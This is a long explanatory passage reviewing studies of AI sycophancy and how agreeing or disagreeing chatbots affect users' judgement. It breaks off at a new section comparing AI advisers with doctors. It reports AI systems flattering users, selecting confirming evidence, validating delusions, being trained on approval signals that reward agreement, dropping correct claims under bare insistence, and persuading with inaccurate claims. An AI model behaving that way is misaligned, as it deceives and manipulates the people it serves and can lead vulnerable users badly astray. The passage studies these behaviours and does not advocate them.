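Doctors often move patients away from the treatment they first preferred, but AI systems more often confirm what users already think, partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If one signal records whether users liked an answer, and users tend to like agreement, training makes the model agree more. This happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes probably weakened the main reward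 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The few users who tried the new version before its release liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

### Advice about personal conflicts

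Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI approves of what people have done and how that approval affects them. They audited 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. For each model, they calculated the share of approvals among answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action.

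| Prompts | Human approval | Average AI approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, according to readers | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | none given | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The gaps are 48, 51 and 47 points, if one assumes that people would approve of none of the harmful acts, and they average just under 49. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate was zero. For the general requests, the AI rate was 87 per cent, which is 48 points above the human rate of 39. A rate 48 per cent higher than 39 would be only 58 per cent.

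The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero only because of how the researchers chose those posts. The human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint of the paper), and a friend might well have been gentler than either.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how an AI's approval affects people. In two, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version approved about as often as leading commercial systems do.

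Participants who met the sycophantic AI felt more certain they were in the right. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those with the disapproving AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those with the sycophantic one.

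Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. Whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made no difference either. One likely explanation is that the sycophantic replies seldom mentioned the other person's point of view, so participants had fewer reasons to doubt their own side. Many still described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

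The experiments compared an approving AI with a disapproving one and had no group that received no advice. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies, but people often read them as approving. The results would therefore look much the same if the disapproving AI had made people doubt themselves and the approving one had had no effect. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so some of the participants who felt less sure of themselves after talking to the disapproving AI may have been right to begin with.

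### Examples that fit the user's guess

An AI can also mislead someone without praising her, by choosing examples that fit what she already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Its 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind the sequence, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. An AI running on GPT-5.1-Chat then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

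The researchers gave the AI different instructions for five groups.

| What the AI showed | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% |
| Sequences that broke the guessed rule | 14.1% |
| Sequences of its own choosing, while praising the participant | 11.8% |
| Sequences that fitted the guessed rule | 8.4% |
| Sequences of its own choosing, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

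People who used the ordinary chatbot (last row) finished 5.4 points more confident than they began, although about 94 per cent of them were wrong. Confidence rose by 9.5 points in the group whose sequences always fitted their guess and fell by 56.8 points in the group given random sequences. The ordinary chatbot seldom chose sequences that contradicted a narrow guess, while random sequences soon did.

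The gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences is too large to be chance, but the gap between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that broke it could be chance (p = 0.143). About 16 per cent of the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the group whose guesses the AI confirmed. If people in the random group left because they were stuck, that group's success rate may be slightly too high. The group that received praise did no worse than the group with the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples did more damage than the compliments.

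Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational person would make this mistake if she didn't know how the AI chose its examples. Suppose the sequences use only even numbers up to 20. There are 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, and eight of them go up by two. If the AI shows her 8-10-12 and she assumes it picked at random from the sequences that obey the rule, this sequence is 125 times as likely under her narrow rule (numbers that go up by two) as under the true one (any even numbers). She should then become much more confident in her rule. But if the AI picked 8-10-12 because she had proposed the narrow rule, she would have seen a similar sequence whichever rule was true, so it isn't evidence for either.

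They also prove, more generally, that if 60 out of 100 such people favour one rule at the start, then on average 60 will favour it at the end, however many examples they see. Each person becomes more certain of the rule she started with.

The same thing could happen to Maya if she asks for examples of people who left office jobs to open cafés, and the AI, noticing her enthusiasm, describes three who did well. All three stories may be true, and she may weigh them sensibly, so in that respect she is still thinking for herself. But she doesn't know that the AI chose success stories because she was enthusiastic, so she can't allow for that when she judges them.

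### When users expect flattery

People who have used chatbots for a while may learn to discount their enthusiasm. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) present a simple model of this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. The AI in their model balances reporting its honest estimate of the best answer against pleasing the user, so it shifts what it reports somewhat toward the answer the user favours. A user who knows roughly how large the shift is can reverse it.

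Suppose Maya thinks the café will cover its costs after 4 months, while Tom, who is planning a similar one, thinks it will take 12. The AI's honest estimate is 9 months, but it shifts this two months toward each person's own estimate, telling Maya 7 and Tom 11. Each then averages their own estimate with what they believe the AI's honest estimate to be.

| | Maya's final estimate | Tom's final estimate | Gap |
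|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Shift of 2 months, which both expect | 6.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Shift of 2 months, which neither expects | 5.5 | 11.5 | 6 |
| Shift of 6 months, which neither expects | 3.5 | 13.5 | 10 |

If both expect the shift, they recover the honest 9, and the flattery does no harm. If neither expects it, they still move closer together, but by less. They move apart only when the unexpected part of the shift is more than half of the original gap between them. The general formula is:

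change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original gap]

Here *w* is the weight users give to the advice, one half in this example. Users who are unsure how much an AI is flattering them should give its advice less weight, so unpredictable flattery makes the advice less useful even to people who correct for flattery well on average.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested the effect of advice on 1,510 Americans in March 2026. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and a fund, or sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once or chatted for a few minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some chats the AI had ordinary instructions, and in others it was told to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

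The ordinary AI was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without AI, their choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the chat narrowed this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the gap to widen. When the AI had instructions to be more sycophantic, 77 per cent of its considerations were supportive, and the gap was about the same as without AI.

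This is better evidence than Cheng and colleagues' about what ordinary AI advice does, because it includes people who received no advice. It is weaker evidence that users recognize flattery and discount it. Participants who used AI at least once a week converged more than the others, as the model predicts if people learn to do this with experience. But frequent users may instead trust AI more, and in the formula a larger *w* also narrows the gap. A simpler explanation is that the AI's advice, though slanted, included things people hadn't thought of.

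Whether convergence is good depends on the decision. On questions with a correct answer, such as the tax bill, participants who chatted with the ordinary AI were slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. How much to give a stranger has no correct answer. If two people with different values give more similar amounts after talking to the same AI, they may both have noticed something important or both drifted towards the AI's view. Some defenders of deferring worry about the second possibility because it reduces variety.

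### How a careful reasoner can still spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) reach a much gloomier conclusion in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of first talking to a chatbot, he came to believe he was living in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut himself off from his family.

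Their simulated user begins undecided between a truth and a falsehood, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she has a 70 per cent chance of saying so.
2. The AI looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
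3. It reports one piece. An impartial AI picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the AI is impartial.

Each report that favours the falsehood multiplies the odds she gives it by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. One such report takes her from 50 to 60 per cent confidence in it. Once she has heard twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it, she is over 99 per cent sure. Because the AI's reports follow her opinions, a chance remark early on can start a run of reports in the same direction.

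Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the AI was sycophantic in every round, half of the simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. Even when it was sycophantic in only one round out of ten, users became that sure significantly more often than with an impartial AI.

Forbidding the AI to make things up reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the AI could still choose which true evidence to show. Each piece of evidence has a 40 per cent chance of favouring the falsehood, so with two to choose from, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64 per cent. An agreeable AI can show a mistaken user such evidence whenever it is available, while an impartial AI would give her misleading evidence in only 40 per cent of rounds.

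The researchers also simulated users who knew that the AI might be sycophantic and tried to work out how sycophantic it was as they went along. Fewer of these users spiralled, but some still did. Chandra and colleagues compare them to a judge who knows exactly how a prosecutor selects evidence but still convicts more often because of that selection. The remaining risk must be small. By a standard result in probability, a reasoner who starts at 50 per cent, and whose beliefs about her adviser are right on average, will reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood no more than about one time in a hundred. Real people are less careful. Torres and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they carried on spiralling.

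The two models differ most in what the AI's message contains. Conlon and Schwardmann's AI always starts from an honest estimate and shifts it by a fairly predictable amount, so the user can roughly recover the estimate by subtracting the shift. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the AI may report a fact only because it suits the user, or invent one, so the user can't subtract a slant to find out what an impartial adviser would have said. Their user also talks with the AI for 100 rounds, and each opinion she states shapes the next report, while Conlon and Schwardmann's user hears a single message. Chandra and colleagues' naive user doesn't know that the AI flatters people, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's typical user knows its average slant.

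They also measure different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann calculate the average gap between two groups, and Chandra and colleagues count the people who end up at an extreme. Both could be right about the same system, which might bring most of its users closer together and lead a few badly astray. Maya's single question about how long a café takes to cover its costs is similar to what Conlon and Schwardmann studied. Someone who returns every night to discuss whether her landlord is plotting against her is closer to Chandra and colleagues' simulation. The experiment with 1,510 people can't rule out that danger, because its conversations lasted about three minutes.

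### Signs of harm in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases among 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 60 per cent of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate the conversations for three kinds of potential harm:

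- In reality distortion, the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for instance because the AI confirms that the government is watching her.
- In value judgement distortion, the user hands her moral judgements to the AI, for instance by asking it to tell her whether she is a good person.
- In action distortion, the user hands over actions that ought to express her own values, for instance by sending her partner messages that the AI has scripted.

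Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

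In the cases of reality distortion, the AI tended to validate what the user already believed and seldom invented facts. The user then built on its answer and returned for more validation. Most of these conversations escalated, much as Chandra and colleagues' model would predict.

Users tended to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average, for every kind of distortion. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users' own judgements or actions had clearly gone wrong, often because the users already regretted them. This is roughly what one would expect, since people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.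 A company training on these ratings would therefore be rewarding some of the conversations it should worry about most. However, users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more candid reply to the same message.

All these figures concern potential harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has the same kind of potential to harm a patient, because she controls his prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness. Whether she does harm depends on how she treats him. They found signs of actual harm much less often. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and in many cases acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message the AI wrote and then told it, "it wasn't me". They found no cases of actual harm involving value judgements. The true rates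 are probably higher, since many people who regret taking advice never go back to tell the adviser.

The value-judgement category has another weakness. An AI scores best if it helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. In a related test of how training rewards such behaviour, the researchers counted a direct answer to a request for a moral verdict as disempowering, and a refusal or a question about the user's own values as acceptable. By that standard, an AI that told Maya it would keep a larger reserve might score worse than one that evaded her question. The rates for this category may therefore include some candid advice that people wanted and were able to reject.

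### Accuracy, approval and newer models

If users reward agreement, a more accurate AI may be less popular. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) examined this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge, but they differed when a simulated user kept challenging their answers to factual questions.

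| Instructions | Accuracy after repeated challenges |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| None | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, participants gave the accurate version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any of the others, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions (3.73 against 4.26). Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37 per cent of discussions, whichever version they used. Their confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6 per cent of those with the version without special instructions, though this difference is less certain.

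In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with the AI's feedback. They added more words after feedback from the accurate version than from the mildly sycophantic one, but the finished emails were about equally good in all four groups.

The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in policy discussions, where there was often no right answer, so participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers over right ones. The instructions changed the AI's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how the accurate version spoke to them. If so, a more tactful version might close much of the gap in approval.

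People also seem to dislike contradiction more than they want extra flattery. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a great deal. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic AI less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points out of five. Companies that follow their users' preferences may therefore have little reason to make their systems either more or less sycophantic.

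The most recent measurements fit this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including systems in use in September 2026 such as GPT-5.6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary AI in the experiment, and sycophancy has not changed noticeably since 2024. But the researchers rated only each model's first reply, so these figures can't show whether newer models give way when a user pushes back, or how they behave a hundred rounds into a conversation.

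## What a disagreeing AI does to its users' judgement

An AI that tells a user her forecast omits a tax won't help her much if it drops the point as soon as she objects. Tests that score only a model's first reply can't detect this, so some researchers have added a turn in which the user pushes back.

### How models respond to pushback

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues asked 14 models 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, then challenged every answer with stock objections. Some objections attacked the claim ("That's completely false"), and others attacked the model's reasoning or its right to give advice ("You're not qualified to advise on this"). Another model then sorted the 32,340 replies by what happened to the original claim.

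| What the reply did with the original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Kept it | 65.0% |
| Softened it | 18.4% |
| Dropped it without offering another | 15.1% |
| Replaced it with a different claim | 1.5% |

The tone of a reply was a poor guide to its content. The AI apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in about 85 per cent of replies, and openly resisted in only 2.3 per cent. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, but the AI kept its original claim in 59 per cent of those. If the AI answers Maya's objection with "You're right, I apologise" and later repeats its point about the tax, she may reasonably think it has withdrawn the point, so its disagreement is no longer candid.

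When the question asked for advice, models also referred the user to an outside authority, such as a professional, in 28 per cent of replies, rising to 57 per cent for health and 49 per cent for law. A referral is often good advice, but it can also end a disagreement without resolving it. If the AI tells Maya to see an accountant, she still doesn't know whether it thinks the tax is missing.

Models differed widely. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent. More capable models were not consistently more likely to keep their claims, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did so far less often than average. Newer models have since replaced several of these, and each conversation contained only one objection. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a test in which users repeatedly made the same false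 statement to seven models. The models affirmed it in between 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of their responses, and some swung unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

Instructions can make a model less likely to affirm a user's false beliefs. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes 1,280 simulated conversations in which eight models talked to users with delusions; no real patients took part. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of replies affirming a delusion by 73.8 per cent.

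### Giving way to a reason and giving way to insistence

A model that never changed its answer would be as bad an adviser as one that always did. Whether it should change its answer depends on whether the user has supplied any evidence, and even an unexplained objection can be weak evidence. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96 per cent of the models' factual answers were correct before anyone challenged them. Suppose users object to 60 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they will object to 24 of the 40 wrong ones and 48 of the 960 right ones. So 48 of the 72 answers they object to, or about 67 per cent, are right. The AI should recheck such an answer, but it has no good reason to abandon it.

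Saying "that's wrong" a second time adds almost no evidence, because someone who objected once will probably repeat herself whether or not she is right. Giving a reason adds more. For example, Maya is much more likely to say she entered the tax under "wages" if she did, and the AI can check the line.

The stock objections in the 14-model test contained no reasons, and the researchers used them against both right and wrong answers, so a model that dropped a correct fact in response was giving way to insistence. The advice questions are harder to judge, since a model that softens its medical advice after a warning that the advice "could cause real harm" may just be sensibly cautious.

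An AI's replies also depend on what it knows about the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared nine models' replies with and without a short profile of an imaginary user, which included traits such as age, education and personality. A judging model then picked the more validating or more accommodating reply in each pair. If it picked the replies written with the profile 50 per cent of the time, the profile made no difference.

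| Task | Personalised reply was more validating | Personalised reply gave more ground |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 26.8% (accepted the user's framing of the problem) |
| Judging a user who was at fault | 63.8% | 50.9% (accepted the user's framing) |
| Debate, after the user disagreed | not compared | 72.6% (was open to the user's position) |

Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal information makes a model more independent as an adviser and less independent as a peer. However, they inferred the roles from the tasks, and the tasks differed in other ways. Users pushed back in the debates but not when asking for personal advice. A simpler explanation would also fit the results. Knowing about a user may help an AI question the user's plan at first but make it give way more readily once the user argues.

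A longer test, in which one model defended a position for ten rounds against another model playing the user, partly supports this. The defending model gave way more often as the rounds went on. Adding a profile of the user made no clear difference by itself. But when the model playing the user drew on invented personal experience in its rebuttals, the odds of the defender giving way were about 2.4 times as high in debates, and about 4.6 times as high when it was defending the user's long-term goal against something she wanted immediately.

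Some of that shift may have been justified. A user's old knee injury is a good reason to change her training plan, though her life story is rarely a reason to change one's view on whether biofuels cut emissions. Kelley and Riedl counted both kinds of change as giving way. To separate deferring from learning, researchers would have to compare rebuttals that contain a relevant new fact with equally long and personal ones that don't.

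### How people respond to a challenging AI

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest experiment so far. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans used an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI at all. The neutral AI set out several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one was instructed to point out flaws and contradictions. Participants who used an AI had 12 conversations about choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

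Compared with both other groups, people with the agreeable AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They were also more certain of their views than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more so than people with the neutral one. This suggests that the challenges lowered certainty more than the agreement raised it. The researchers didn't score participants' choices, so the results don't show whether the challenged participants made better ones.

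About 16 per cent of participants in the AI groups failed to complete all the sessions, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the group with the challenging AI and the others. But participants were paid to come back, so this is weak evidence about whether people would keep using a challenging AI at home.

In a further experiment, 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, unlabelled, and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the agreeable AI. The test statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report implies that the other two received about 25 and 20 per cent, so at least a fifth of participants preferred the AI that argued with them. Those who chose the agreeable AI tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose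 the challenging AI more often called its advice the most objective.

Braden Hall and William Hart looked more directly at learning in *Does AI encourage lax thinking* (2026). By Lee's account, 438 people each discussed one of their own relationship problems with a validating chatbot, a challenging chatbot or a popular chatbot on its default settings. Those who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

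Hall and Hart plausibly treat the longer messages as a sign that people were thinking harder, but an adviser who keeps objecting also gives people more to answer, and they may write more just to defend what they already believed. People's feeling that they have learned something is also an unreliable measure of learning. When Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared physics classes at Harvard, students in the more demanding classes scored higher on a test of the material but felt that they had learned less.

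PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports a similar split on political topics between what people enjoy and what shifts their views. In three experiments, Steve Rathje and colleagues had participants discuss issues such as gun control with an agreeing or disagreeing chatbot, and rate their opinion and certainty before and after. They found that the disagreeing chatbot made people less extreme and less certain, but people enjoyed it less and considered it highly biased, while they saw the agreeing one as unbiased.

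One of these experiments separated the effects of facts and validation. The one-sided facts in the agreeing chatbot's answers made people more extreme and more certain, whereas its validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same holds for disagreement, an AI could give Maya unwelcome facts in a friendly tone without losing much of their effect. These results don't show whether the participants' new views on gun control were better than their old ones.

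### When disagreement persuades too well

An adviser who argues well can change people's minds without improving their judgement. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how strongly AI persuades people. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

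Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

The researchers also used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims probably didn't make it more persuasive, since telling a model to invent evidence didn't significantly increase its effect. It's more likely that accuracy fell because a model making a great many claims runs out of well-supported ones. Maya would find such an adviser hard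 to resist, because she couldn't check two dozen claims about cafés during a conversation.

These models were instructed to persuade people, and an adviser that only states its assessment and its main reason may not make the same errors. But the results are still a reason not to judge a disagreeing AI by how many minds it changes, because training a model on that measure might well make it more persuasive and less truthful.

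The most encouraging evidence concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. Belief didn't fall when a participant named a real conspiracy, so the fact that an AI argued with people doesn't fully explain the effect.

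The effects of political persuasion faded faster. In Hackenburg's experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. The two studies also differed in their topics, their models and how closely the AI engaged with what each person had said, so we can't conclude from them that true corrections last longer than mere persuasion.

Costello and other colleagues then tested whether the method works better when the AI argues for the truth. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. A version without the usual safeguards was as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it, and the standard version did almost the same. Participants rated the AI more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling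 the AI to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracies, and a later corrective conversation reversed the beliefs the AI had created.

Together, the two conspiracy studies suggest that people respond to apparent evidence and can't easily tell whether it is sound. The adviser's accuracy therefore matters more than its willingness to disagree. This also limits what a lasting change of belief can prove, because people can hold on to well-argued falsehoods too.

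### When the AI disagrees and is wrong

Wrong advice from an AI can make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and let them leave questions unanswered. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that with AI advice, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44 to 3 per cent and accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent, while confidence nearly doubled. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen without their asking. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones helped, but people still said "I don't know" much less often than they did without AI.

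*"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports a similar result from experiments with 1,372 people on reasoning problems. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time. A conversational manner may make such errors harder to notice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research at Penn State in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was wrong. Giving them a way to verify its answers made them more sceptical.

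None of this shows how often people abandon a correct answer, because participants hadn't given one before seeing the advice. Medical researchers have measured this directly. Kate Goddard and colleagues (2014), in *Automation Bias*, asked 26 British GPs to choose prescriptions for 20 imaginary patients, then showed them computer advice that was sometimes wrong and let them revise their choices. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) did something similar with 28 pathologists, who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice led the pathologists to abandon a correct first assessment in 7 per cent of cases.

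The GPs' results show how a harmful effect can hide inside a good average. Their accuracy rose from 50.4 to 58.3 per cent. They corrected a wrong prescription in 13.1 per cent of cases and abandoned a right one in 5.2 per cent. In other words, the advice rescued about 26 per cent of the prescriptions that had started out wrong and spoiled about 10 per cent of those that had started out right. The overall change follows from a simple formula:

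change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those rescued) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled)

Suppose a more expert group starts with 90 per cent accuracy and responds to the same advice at the same rates. The advice corrects wrong answers in 2.6 per cent of all cases and turns right answers wrong in 9.3 per cent, so accuracy falls to about 83 per cent. At these rates, advice helps only people who would otherwise be right less than about 72 per cent of the time. Experts may be better at resisting wrong advice, but the example shows why an AI that usually improves its users' answers can still make some users less accurate. Maya could be like the first group on tax and like the expert group on what her regular customers will pay for lunch.

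The GPs used older software that gave its advice without discussing it further. A conversational AI can defend its mistake, and no experiment described here measures how many correct answers people abandon after several rounds of argument with one.

### Telling better judgement from a changed opinion

Accuracy is the obvious first measure when a question has a right answer, but on its own it can reward blind reliance. For example, an AI might contradict 100 people's answers to yes-or-no questions. One group accepts every correction, while another accepts 80 per cent of the right corrections and 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

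| | Correct afterwards if the AI is right in 90 disagreements | Correct afterwards if the AI is right in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| People who accept every correction | 90 | 50 |
| People who accept mostly the right ones | 80 | 80 |

When the AI is reliable, the group that accepts its corrections uncritically does better, which is the argument for letting an authority's view replace one's own. Researchers can see which group can tell good corrections from bad ones only when the AI is less reliable. An experiment on judgement therefore has to include some disagreements in which the AI is wrong, and researchers have to tell participants afterwards which ones those were. They should also record each person's answer before the AI gives its own, or they will miss the correct answers that people abandon.

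Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose Maya predicts that each of ten cafés will survive, and six do. If she was 90 per cent sure each time, her score is 0.33. If she was 60 per cent sure, it is 0.24. A challenging AI that lowered her confidence from 90 to 60 per cent would have improved her judgement here without changing her predictions. If nine cafés had survived, the same drop in confidence would have made her judgement worse, so a drop in confidence is not enough to show that her judgement has improved.

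Asking people for their reasons helps separate those who understood an argument from those who gave in to it. As with patients, researchers could ask Maya some weeks later for her reasons and the best objection to them. They should also ask what she would do if the tax rules were different, because people can repeat an argument they don't understand. They should accept "The AI told me, and I checked its figure with the tax office" as a good answer, since reasons for trusting a source are part of epistemic autonomy, but they should not accept "It seemed so sure."

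Testing people without the AI shows whether they can use what they learned. In the four-week experiment on fake news, the AI's help made people more accurate during the sessions, but MIT Media Lab reports that by the fourth week they did worse on their own after using it than they had at the beginning. They had particular trouble spotting fake items, while their accuracy on real news stayed fairly stable. People who read the news every day need this skill. Maya can safely forget how the tax works if she has an accountant, but she will have to judge suppliers, staff and landlords herself, often in a conversation where she can't stop to consult anyone.

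Researchers can't measure accuracy on how much security she should want, because they have no known right answer to check against. They could instead randomly assign people with plans like hers to an AI that argues for a larger reserve or one that argues for a smaller one, and follow them for some months. If each group just adopts its AI's view, the AI has changed their opinions, but there is no sign that it has helped them judge. It would be a better sign if people who dread debt chose larger reserves than people who don't, whichever AI they had talked to, and could explain why the best opposing argument hadn't persuaded them.

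## Applying the clinical lessons to AI: when to speak, how firmly and when to stop

A doctor may argue for one treatment and then help the patient go ahead with another. How far an AI system should do the same depends on how closely its position resembles a doctor's, and the two positions are quite different in several respects.

### How an AI adviser differs from a doctor

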